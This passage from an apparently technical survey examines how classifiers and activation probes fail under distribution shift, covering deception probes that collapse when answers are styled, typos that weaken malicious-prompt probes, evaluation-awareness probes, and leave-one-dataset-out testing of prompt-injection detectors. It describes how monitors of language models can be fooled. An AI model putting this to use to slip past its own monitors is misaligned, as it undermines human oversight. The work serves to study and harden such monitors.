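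*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) made this kind of adjustment for African American English. It tested six toxicity and sentiment methods on two online and two spoken datasets, controlling for grammar, types of words and meaning. Most methods were still biased, so differences in content do not explain the whole effect.

### Probes across learner corpora

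The closest test of this kind for probes concerns language learners. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict a writer's level on the European language proficiency scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. They used 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages: Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian and Portuguese. They trained linear, ordinal and logistic regression and two small neural networks on activations from every fifth layer of seven embedding models, which are language models that turn a text into a vector. For comparison, they trained a classifier on only three surface features: essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

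They scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true levels and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

| | Essays from the same corpora | Essays from a corpus left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
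| Small neural network on Qwen3-8B | 0.740 | 0.473 |
| Linear regression on E5-Large | 0.640 | 0.520 |

The last two rows use each probe's best layer. The average probe lost about 35% of its score, and its lead over the surface features shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. On unseen corpora, linear regression on E5-Large, a much smaller embedding model, did better than the probe that scored best on familiar corpora.

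Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had used language and topic as shortcuts. Each corpus has its own exam questions and its own mix of levels. In the Italian corpus, 775 of the 806 essays are at A2 or B1, while in one of the English corpora, 373 of 488 are at B2 or above. A probe that detects Italian can therefore make a good guess at the level without assessing the writing. On unseen corpora, the predictions were spread more evenly over the levels, as if the probes could no longer use these shortcuts. In the final layer of one embedding model, the lowest scores were for Estonian and Arabic, the only languages in the study outside the Indo-European family.

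This evidence fits the explanation but is indirect, since the researchers did not vary language and topic separately. The metric may also account for some of the loss. Kappa tends to be lower when the true levels are close together, because chance agreement is then already high, and some single corpora cover a narrower range of levels than the pooled corpora. The score for the surface features also fell, although these features contain no direct information about topic. The researchers cite a study by Chi and colleagues in which essay-scoring probes showed no comparable loss on new exam questions, and they note that the essays all came from similar American students. A new topic alone may therefore lower scores only slightly.

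Leaving out a corpus changes the learners, but also the language, the questions, the mix of levels and how the levels were decided, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of population. For one corpus, three raters scored each essay and the researchers averaged their ratings. For another, 37 people compared essays in pairs, and for a third, each essay was given the level of the course the learner attended. The same essay might get a different level under each method, so part of the loss in performance could come from concept shift caused by the change in labelling.

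Two of the corpora are in Portuguese, so training on one and testing on the other would hold the language fixed, although one contains exam essays and the other takes its levels from courses. To isolate population, researchers would need the same raters to judge learners with different first languages who answer the same questions in the same language.

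## Stylistic shift

A stylistic shift changes how people say something but not the fact that fixes the label. Take the classifier that flags messages asking for medical advice. It should flag all four of these:

| Style | Message |
|---|---|
| Plain | Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets? |
| Formal | I should be grateful for guidance on whether ibuprofen is compatible with my blood pressure medication. |
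| Text message | ok 2 take ibuprofen w my bp tabs?? |
| Form | Medicine: ibuprofen. Already taking: blood pressure tablets. Safe together? Yes / No |

A pharmacist would give the same answer to all four messages. But a classifier trained only on plain messages may have learned to rely on the phrase "Can I take", which appears in none of the other three.

Whether a change is purely stylistic depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. If it detects politeness, rewriting a formal message in the style of a text message changes the correct label as well as the style.

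### Dimensions of style

Style can vary in several ways, and one rewrite often changes more than one of them:

- Register is the level of formality that suits a situation, as in a letter to a judge or a note to a friend.
- Genre is the kind of text, defined by its purpose, such as a textbook, an interview or a complaint.
- Dialect is the vocabulary and grammar of a region or social group. It often changes along with the population of users.
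- Spelling includes typing errors, abbreviations, capital letters and punctuation.
- Layout is the arrangement on the page, such as bullet points, headings or a list of answer options.

Researchers who build language technology often call any mixture of these a "domain". *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) formally defines a domain as a set of possible inputs together with their distribution *p*(*x*), but notes that in practice people use the word for whatever a given dataset contains. *Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models* (2020) quotes Finkel and Manning, who say the word can mean a topic, the difference between speech and writing, or the difference between formal prose and text messages.

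Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, proposed replacing the idea of separate domains with a "variety space". Its dimensions include language, dialect, genre, topic and the writer's age, along with others that nobody has identified yet. A dataset is then a sample

*D* ~ *P*(*X*, *Y* | *V*)

where *V* is the combination of these factors behind the data. Even samples from a single website can differ widely in these factors. Plank trained a program on newspaper text to label each word's part of speech, then tested it on two samples of tweets. It was right on 92.3% of words in one and 67.2% in the other, against 97.9% on newspaper text. In the first sample 28% of the words were absent from the training data, and in the second 52%. "Tested on Twitter" describes both results.

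The dimensions are also hard to tell apart by eye. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2024), 12 people sorted English text into 11 genres, with three people judging each item. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for passages of five sentences. The majority choice matched the true source for 68% of sentences and 81% of passages. All three readers mistook a line from a novel, "Is that all that's left?", for conversation. In a test of genre shift, short messages may therefore give too little sign of their genre for anyone to confirm that it changed.

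### Eight styles of deception

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a May 2026 preprint by Sachin Kumar, reports the largest losses from a change of style in recent probe research. Kumar tested Google's open Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. Logistic-regression probes used the activations at the last token of the answer to predict which instruction the model had received. On new answers of the same kind, their AUROC was at least 0.998 at every model size.

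Kumar then added a line to both instructions, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." For each of eight styles he collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers and scored them with the original probes. This table gives the AUROC:

| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Shakespearean | 0.657 | 0.865 | 0.643 | 0.534 |
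| Childlike | 0.727 | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.441 |
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
| Slang | 0.681 | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.476 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Poetic | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.613 | 0.487 |
| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 |
| Mean of the eight | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

On the 27B model, the probe did no better than guessing. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues that the probe had learned. That fits the decline from 4B to 27B, but it doesn't explain why the probe's performance dropped more on the 1B model, which he says follows such instructions poorly, than on the 4B model.

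In a second experiment, he added answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data and tested on the other four. The mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. He concludes that the collapse was an artefact of narrow training data.

The increase from 0.485 in the first experiment to 0.983 in the second may not be due to more varied training, because the second experiment also read the 27B model at layer 34 instead of layer 27. The second experiment included a comparison probe trained without styled data. The next table shows means over the four unseen styles only.

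| | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no styled training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, no styled training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four styles added | 0.979 | 0.983 |

At 27B, the AUROC rose by 0.498, but 0.436 of that gain came before Kumar added any styled data to the training set. He acknowledges the change of layer and treats only the comparison within the second experiment as valid. In that comparison, adding styles raised the AUROC by 0.062. This is still a useful gain, since it removes more than three-quarters of the remaining ranking errors, but the result also suggests that the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of training data. The styled data may have influenced the choice of layer, however, because he reselected it during the augmented training.

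It is also unclear what the probes detected. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers contained the correct answer because the model had failed to lie. The probes scored these as highly as the successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both groups in the 4B and 27B models. Kumar infers that the probes detect a model working under an instruction to deceive, whether or not it deceives.

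The styles also came from instructions. When a model is told to talk like a pirate, its activations at the end of its answer may reflect that instruction as well as the pirate words in the text. The test therefore changes the prompt and the style together. One could separate them by keeping the pirate answers, deleting the pirate instruction from the prompt, running the model over the text again and applying the same probe. If the AUROC recovered, the instruction would have caused the drop. This control matters for monitoring because users who write in an unusual style rarely include an instruction that mentions it.

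### Ordinary typos

Typing errors are a more common change than pirate talk, and they occur without instructing a model to produce them. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) cite an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typos or grammatical errors. They trained probes on last-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets.

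They then edited the test prompts with up to five changes, wherever the text allowed:

1. A final question mark became a full stop.
2. One letter of the last word became its neighbour on the keyboard.
3. A word at least three positions earlier got the same kind of typo.
4. A letter just before a punctuation mark became a capital.
5. A final full stop appeared or disappeared.

The average prompt received 3.3 character edits. These are the results for a linear probe that reads only the last token of the user's message:

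| | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 97.4% | 85.4% |

AUROC barely changed, but at a false positive rate of 1% the share of missed attacks rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. Only a small part of the ranking had changed, but that part affects how many attacks are caught at a strict threshold. Resetting the threshold doesn't solve this, because these figures already use a threshold reset for the edited prompts.

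David and colleagues traced the loss to where the probe reads. At the token with the typo, the activation vector kept its length but turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer. If a vector of length *R* turns by an angle θ, its tip moves a distance of

2*R* · sin(θ/2)

and a linear probe's score can change by at most that distance times the length of its weight vector *w*. A turn of 43° moves the tip by 0.73*R*, and one of 5° by only 0.09*R*. The effect faded quickly along the text, to under 15% of its original size about ten tokens later. So a typo early in a long message hardly affects a probe that reads the last token, while one at the end can do great damage. Replacing a final question mark with a slash turned the vector at the reading point by 26°, about three-quarters of the average angle between two unrelated prompts.

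They compared five probe designs on these edits and on a harsher test with a typo in every second word. The table gives the percentage-point change in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Probe | Typos mostly near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
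| Learned weighted average of all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points on the first test, about as much as the linear probe, so using a more powerful classifier on the same token didn't help. The network that averaged over all tokens was the most robust on one test and the least robust on the other. Anyone who claims that a probe withstands typos has to specify how many typos the test text contained and where they appeared.

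Two remedies still used a single reading point. Training on prompts with random combinations of similar errors raised recall on the edited prompts from 85.4% to 93.8%, with no loss on clean ones. The second remedy appends a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message, reads the activation at the end of it, and discards the passage before the model replies. By then the disturbance from the errors has mostly faded. With a probe retrained for this reading point, recall was 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on prompts with typos.

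These figures come from test prompts drawn from the same 29 datasets as the training prompts. David and colleagues also left each dataset out of training in turn. On the seven datasets that contain both classes, the ordinary probe's average recall was only 38.9% without typos and 3.5 points lower with them. The appended passage raised recall without typos to 47.2%, but typos then lowered it by 4.5 points, so the passage no longer made the probe more resistant to typos.

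Noise can also change which of two classifiers is better. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), fine-tuning on clean examples put one text classifier 1.2 points ahead of another on clean English, but it fell 2.7 points behind under the heaviest mixture of typos, swapped words and missing punctuation. Swapping neighbouring words or dropping punctuation made almost no difference on its own, but a few typos could reverse confident decisions.

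### Checking a rewritten test set

All these tests assume that rewriting a text doesn't change its label. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that it is hard to automatically produce paraphrases that preserve the meaning and are unusual enough to be a real shift. Three checks can catch most of the problems.

In blind relabelling, people label the original and rewritten texts in random order, without seeing the old labels or knowing which texts were rewritten. Suppose the new labels disagree with the old ones on 3% of the originals and 8% of the rewrites. The 3% is disagreement that occurs without any rewriting, so the rewriting accounts for about 5 points. If a detector's accuracy fell by 12 points on the rewrites, up to 5 of those points could come from wrong labels in the test set.

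David and colleagues ran a related check, using a language model to compare a chatbot's replies to 594 clean and edited prompts and judge whether the chatbot had understood the same request. The language model judged that it had in 94.6% of cases. For the milder edits, the figure was at least 96% for every model and class of prompt, but it fell as low as 84% with a typo in every second word, so the results of the harsher test are less certain. The check also depends on the chatbot's ability to read typos, which is not quite the same as whether a person would still give the prompt its old label.

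Length matching divides texts into bins by length and draws equal numbers from both classes in each bin. This stops a probe from using length as a shortcut, for instance when a rewrite lengthens one class more than the other. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used it for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or used. The test prompts were benchmark questions with a median of 248 characters, and the everyday prompts came from real conversations with a median of 113. Devbunova used 30 bins and kept 1,076 prompts of each kind.

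A text-only baseline is a simple classifier that uses the words but not the activations. Developers train it on the same examples as the probe and test it on the same rewrites. If it does as well as the probe, word choice is enough to pass the test, and the probe's score is no evidence that the activations contributed anything. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, and with random probes.

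Kumar ran a word-based baseline on his unstyled answers and got an AUROC between about 0.48 and 0.56, so the words of an answer were little help in telling whether the model had been instructed to lie. This result fits poorly with his suggestion that the probes had relied on stylistic cues such as hedging, although a classifier that only counts words could miss some of these cues. It fits better with the idea that the probes picked up traces of the instruction.

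Devbunova's study shows how much a careless rewrite can distort a result. Her probe had learned to separate benchmark questions, many of them multiple-choice, from everyday prompts. She had a language model rewrite everyday prompts as benchmark questions. At first the probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, but some contained answers that the language model had filled in. After she removed these, the figure rose to 94–95%. When she had everyday prompts rewritten in formal academic language with the same layout, the probe still classified almost none of them as tests. The probe therefore responded to layout but barely to register, which a test that changed both at once would not have shown.

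Blind relabelling would raise a problem here too. The correct label for a rewritten prompt was "everyday use", because a real user had once asked the question. A reader who saw only the finished multiple-choice question would probably call it a test, since the rewrite had removed the evidence of its origin. The result is good evidence that the probe relies on layout, but the 94.5% "error" rate depends partly on the choice to label texts by origin.

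### Does training on more styles produce generalisation?

If a probe handles new styles after developers add varied styles to its training data, it may have learned something about deception that doesn't depend on style. Another way to describe the result is that the added data widened the training distribution, so the new styles now lie inside it or close to its edge.

Kumar's results give the first view some support. The gain on the four test styles, none of which appeared in training, was 0.062 at 27B, not far below the gain of 0.085 on the training styles. The score on sarcasm, the hardest test style, rose from 0.793 to 0.932, although training on pirate talk and robotic monotone would not obviously help with sarcasm.

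The similarities between the training and test data support the second view. Every styled answer in both came from the same base model, the same pool of questions and the same pair of instructions, with one line about style added. A probe could learn to ignore the effects of such a line without learning anything about honesty. Kumar himself thinks the equal scores for successful and failed lies are better explained by a more robust detector of the prompt than by a detector of deception. He also ran tests across different kinds of deception, which address that question more directly than tests on further styles would.

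The two descriptions are compatible as long as the claim names the family of styles. Under the third of the five conditions for a genuine shift, the training data must not already cover the new values of the factor. Shakespearean English meets this condition as a style, but not as an answer written under a style instruction, because the training set already contains four kinds of those. The result supports a claim about other styles requested in the prompt, which can be enough for a company whose users stay within that family. It doesn't show how the probe would do on typos, dialects or text written by people.

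The second description fits Devbunova's study better. She trained another probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout, and it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten everyday prompts. But she tested it on a random fifth of the same pooled data, so the test was in-distribution. Each combination also came from its own source or procedure, so the probe could have succeeded by learning to recognise all four.

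Training on more varied text can repair the damage from a stylistic shift only if the activations still carry the relevant information after the style changes. Haller and colleagues tested this by training and testing probes on text altered in the same way, so the style was already familiar from training. The probes used activations from ten language models to separate true statements from false ones. The alterations included typos, stray punctuation, translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. On the original version of the simplest dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.96. It fell for both linear and non-linear probes as the text became less predictable to the language model. The drop ranged from slight in one small Gemma model to steep in the largest Llama model.

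Narrow training data therefore can't explain all of the loss in these truth probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on familiar wording. Part of the loss may have a simpler cause, since a typo in a name or a bad translation can make a statement impossible for any reader to judge. The study's design provides a reference point that the eight-style experiment lacks. A probe trained only on Shakespearean answers would show how much of the signal survives in that style, and so how much of the original probe's loss better training could recover.

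## Test sets made by holding data out

Rewriting a test set takes work and can accidentally change the correct labels. Developers can also create a shift by choosing which of their existing labelled data to hold out of training. A random split holds out individual examples, but other splits hold out every example that shares an author, a template or a source, so recognising one of these from training no longer helps the classifier.

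### What to withhold

| Unit that stays entirely in training or test | Example | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single example | A random fifth of all prompts | The classifier works on more data from the same sources, in the same proportions |
| Author or document | All reviews by one person | It works for new people on the same site |
| Cluster of similar items | All prompts built from one jailbreak template | It works on items that are not near-copies of the training items |
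| Dataset | Every prompt in one public collection | It works on data that someone else collected for the same task |
| Category | Every dataset of attacks hidden in emails or documents | It works on a kind of attack that was absent from training |

A time-based split follows the same logic, with a period as the unit.

Splitting by author or document is important when many examples share a source. One task in *WILDS* is to predict the next token in a Python program. A model predicted class and method names correctly 75.4% of the time in new files from code repositories it had trained on, and 67.9% of the time in files from other repositories. Programmers reuse the names they define, so a random split of files would have overstated the model's accuracy on new projects.

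Holding out whole clusters of similar examples helps when near-copies come from different authors, or when nobody recorded the author. *WILDS* includes a chemistry task, predicting how molecules behave in laboratory tests. A model's average precision was 34.4% with a random split and 27.2% when the test molecules came from structural families absent from training. For text, thousands of the prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime* are built from 76 reusable jailbreaks, which would be natural clusters.

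Near-copies split between the training and test sets usually inflate a score, but they can also lower it. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six safety datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer turns out passable "twenty pound notes", and the harmless one is about "stage money". If a random split put one text in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier that copied the label of the most similar training text would get the test text wrong, so pairs like these should stay in the same set.

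### Leaving out a whole source

Medical researchers have long had a practical reason to hold out whole sources, because hospitals often use models trained on other hospitals' patients. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, trace the idea to two earlier groups. Rakotomalala and colleagues, using hospital wards as their example, found that random folds overestimated performance on new sources, and proposed making each fold from whole sources. Geras and colleagues called this multiple-source cross-validation and showed theoretically that it estimates performance on a new source without bias.

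The usual reference in machine learning is Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, each divided into "domains" such as photos, cartoons and sketches. They held out each domain in turn and trained on the rest. Ordinary training did as well as methods designed to generalize to new domains, and its accuracy depended heavily on which domain was held out. On one dataset, it was 97.8% when photos were held out and 78.0% when cartoons were.

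Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the name "leave-one-domain-out cross-validation" for a narrower method, which chooses a model's settings using only the training domains, holding out each in turn. Its main assumption, they said, is that all the domains, including the future one, are drawn from a common distribution over domains. Later the same year, *WILDS* applied fixed held-out domains to practical problems. A model that recognises tumours in tissue images was right 93.2% of the time on images from hospitals in its training data and 70.3% of the time on images from a new hospital.

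Leinonen and colleagues tested whether leaving out a source predicts performance on a new one, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set aside each source in turn as the "new hospital", ran both kinds of cross-validation on the other four, and compared each estimate with the AUROC that the final model achieved on the source they had set aside. The table shows the average error of the estimates, where a positive number means that the estimate was too high.

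| Classifier | Random folds | One source left out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 |

Leaving out sources removed most of the bias, but single estimates were still unreliable. For the residual network, the errors in these estimates had a standard deviation of 0.137, compared with 0.113 for random folds. A hospital relying on one such estimate could easily have been misled.

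### A shortcut that a random split rewards

Suppose the training data for an attack detector consist of two datasets. One has 1,000 malicious prompts, all of which ask a language model to play a character without safety rules. The other has 1,000 harmless emails. A classifier that reads only the format, calling emails harmless and everything else malicious, scores 100% on any random split. This is what it does with all four combinations of format and intent:

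| | Role-play prompt | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Flagged, correctly | Missed |
| Harmless | Flagged, wrongly | Passed, correctly |

The classifier misses every malicious email, such as one that tells an AI assistant to forward its user's passwords, and flags every harmless role-play request, such as a child asking the model to be a dragon. Its accuracy is 50% on a test set with equal numbers of malicious emails, harmless emails, malicious role-play requests and harmless role-play requests. The random split includes only harmless emails and malicious role-play requests, which the classifier gets right. Devbunova's probe for recognising tests made the same kind of mistake in practice, because it relied on layout at all ten layers she checked.

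LODO can't run on these two datasets alone, because leaving out either one would leave a single class to train on. If the developers add a dataset of malicious emails, LODO reveals the shortcut, because recall is zero when that dataset is left out. If they instead add a second collection of malicious role-play prompts and a second collection of harmless emails, the format classifier scores 100% even under LODO, because whichever dataset they leave out, another with the same format and class remains in training.

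### Fomin's study of malicious prompts

Fomin's benchmark has the same weakness as the two-dataset example, on a larger scale. Fomin pooled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless prompts include office emails from the energy company Enron and several collections of ordinary instructions. He merged two password datasets that shared a system prompt, which left 17 datasets for LODO.

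He repeated the comparison of cross-validation with LODO on three base models besides Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are pooled AUROCs.

| Base model | Cross-validation | LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded scores in the last row differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5.) A smaller training set can't explain the gaps. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the prompts, while LODO trains on at least 85%, because the largest dataset it holds out has 15,000 prompts. David and colleagues, including Fomin, found a similar fall on 29 datasets, from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe design.

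Six of the datasets come with official test sets, on which the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997. The prompts in these test sets come from the same sources as the training prompts, although developers often treat such sets as independent evidence. The next table compares accuracy on each official test set with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The two columns use different samples of prompts.

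| Dataset | Share malicious | Official test set | LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacked instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (overridden instructions) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
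| safeguard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The official test score does not predict the LODO score. Mosscap has the highest official score of the six but loses 20 points under LODO, while safeguard loses almost nothing. Success on one base model also does not carry over to another. When InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs, was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its prompts and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

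A detector can still be useful when its LODO score is well below its cross-validation score. Fomin compared the Llama probe with LlamaGuard, Meta's ready-made guard model, at the same false positive rate of 3.0%. Under LODO, the probe caught 60.4% of the hidden instructions and LlamaGuard caught 27.4%. LlamaGuard did better on plain harmful requests, catching 97.4% to the probe's 63.9%.

### Can a probe tell the datasets apart?

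To test whether the activations reveal a prompt's source, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. This classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation vector as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Accuracy was 89.1% on the raw activations that the safety probe uses. Some datasets are easy to name, such as mosscap, where every prompt contains the same instruction to guard a password.

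The ability to name a dataset would be harmless if the safety probe did not use that information. Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that best separate the datasets and measured how much of the safety probe's weight vector lies along them. They accounted for 9.2% of the vector's norm, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions, so the information about dataset identity and safety partly overlaps.

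He also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table shows how each changed the aggregate LODO result.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset directions from the activations | −1.75 |
| Weighting each prompt by 1 over the size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Weighting by 1 over the square root of that size | −0.5 |
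| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Setting 22 dataset-dependent features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the methods comes close to closing the gap. Fomin says he did not tune them exhaustively and found no adversarial setting that both helped and stayed stable between runs. Removing the dataset directions had large effects that mostly cancelled out, raising accuracy on llmail, a dataset of email attacks, by 21.4 points and lowering it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the dataset directions contain something the safety probe depends on.

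Fomin does not claim that dataset shortcuts cause the gap. He examined the 50 features with the largest weights in a probe trained on the autoencoder's output. For 14 of them (28%), leaving out some dataset cut the weight by more than half or reversed its sign. Removing all 14 changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features made up for them. The count also depends on the cut-off, and other reasonable choices give anything from 14% to 56%.

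### One class per dataset

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. AUROC requires both classes, so Fomin could measure only recall on the attack datasets and the false positive rate on the harmless ones, using a threshold of 0.5. To get an overall AUROC, he pooled the scores from all 17 rounds.

But each round uses a different probe. Judging by the dataset sizes, only about 2% of the malicious–harmless pairs in the pooled AUROC come from the same dataset. The other 98% compare scores from two different probes, such as a password attack scored by the probe trained without mosscap and an email scored by the probe trained without Enron. These scores may not be on the same scale. In datasets that contain both classes, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. The pooled figure of 0.912 therefore doesn't measure the performance of any single probe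 that a company could deploy.

Pooling can also bias the result through the class balance. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied the case where each fold is a single example. Holding out a positive example slightly lowers the share of positives in the training data, and holding out a negative one raises it. Many classifiers' scores move towards the training average, which slightly lowers the scores of held-out positives relative to negatives. On random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. The effect is much smaller when there is a real signal, and correcting it in four published medical analyses raised AUROC by 0.005 to 0.021.

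Leaving out a large dataset that contains only one class changes the class balance of the training data far more than leaving out one example. Without mosscap, 41% of Fomin's training prompts are malicious, and without Enron 52% are. An ordinary probe would lean towards "harmless" when tested on mosscap, which is all attacks, and towards "malicious" when tested on Enron, which is all harmless. Fomin's probe gives the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this bias.

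The six datasets with both classes avoid these problems, since one probe scores all the prompts in each. Their LODO AUROCs range from 0.655 for BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, to 0.994 for safeguard. Fomin also reports the accuracy gap between cross-validation and LODO for five of the six, leaving out BIPIA because 95% of its prompts are malicious. The gap averages 12.5 points and ranges from 3.4 to 22.2, which is good evidence that it is more than a side effect of one-class datasets.

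With BIPIA included, he reports an average drop in accuracy of 41.1 points, which can't be right for the probe in his main results. That probe was 63.1% accurate on BIPIA, so it lost at most 36.9 points there, and it lost no more than 22.2 on any other dataset in the average. The figure may come from a different layer, since accuracy on BIPIA fell below 15% at the earlier layers he tried.

### Seventeen datasets or 105,000 prompts?

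Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUROC. This narrow range treats every prompt as a separate piece of evidence, so it applies to further prompts from the same 17 datasets. For a claim about new datasets, the sample size is 17. The Llama probe's LODO accuracies average 80.6% across datasets, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points, which gives a standard error of roughly

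16.4/√17 ≈ 4 points

Counting prompts instead would give about 0.1 points. Even the larger figure is optimistic if some of the datasets are alike, because there are then effectively fewer than 17.

For the comparison of base models, Fomin chose the layer and reading point by aggregate LODO accuracy, so the held-out datasets helped to tune the probes they were meant to test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider selecting on the test domain a valid way to benchmark. The seven combinations Fomin tried on Llama ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%. His main Llama result, 81.8%, uses the final layer, which he justifies as the usual choice in earlier work. Selection would tend to make LODO scores too high, so the true gaps may be larger than the reported ones. Developers can avoid this by leaving out a second dataset in each round and using only that one to choose the layer.

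### The choice of datasets

LODO is too easy when the datasets resemble one another, as in the example with two role-play collections. Fomin tested this by leaving out whole categories. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests. When he left out one at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of their prompts overall, and when he left out both, it caught 44.6%. The second figure is the better estimate of how the probe would perform on an entirely new kind of attack.

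Withholding more data does not always make the test harder. Accuracy on llmail rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets of hidden instructions were also left out of training. Fomin suggests that those two datasets had caused confusion. For jailbreaks and for hidden instructions as a whole, leaving out the entire category lowered accuracy by at most a point more than leaving out single datasets.

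Duplicates can also weaken the separation between training and test data. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless. Leaving out one dataset does not remove its copies from the others, so LODO does not eliminate this kind of leakage, although he writes that it does. The probe's high LODO accuracy on some harmless sources, such as 99.6% on one collection of instructions, may be partly due to prompts it had already seen. He is probably right that removing the duplicates would widen the gap.

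Datasets that differ from real traffic can give scores that are too high or too low. Mosscap supplies a fifth of all the malicious prompts, and every one tries to extract a password in the same game. A company whose assistant guards no password learns little from a detector's score on these prompts, because the detector could do better or worse on the attacks the company receives. Fomin accepts both this objection and the one about similar datasets. He advises developers to choose datasets that cover distinct kinds of attack and distinct formats, and to check with a classifier that the datasets can be told apart. He also warns that LODO measures static shift, so a small gap doesn't show that a detector will withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

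The check he proposes can reveal when two datasets are nearly the same but is a weak test of variety, since even collections of film and business reviews are easy to tell apart. To judge what a LODO score covers, a reader needs to know how people collected, formatted and labelled each dataset, and which combinations of format and class appear in only one of them.

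## Test sets made by collecting or writing new data

Holding out part of a dataset cannot test a combination of features that the dataset lacks, such as harmless role-play when all the role-play prompts are malicious. Developers have to write such examples or collect them elsewhere.

### Editing items to break a shortcut

Developers who suspect that a detector relies on a shortcut can edit examples so that the suspect feature and the correct label no longer go together, then compare the detector's scores on the original and edited examples.

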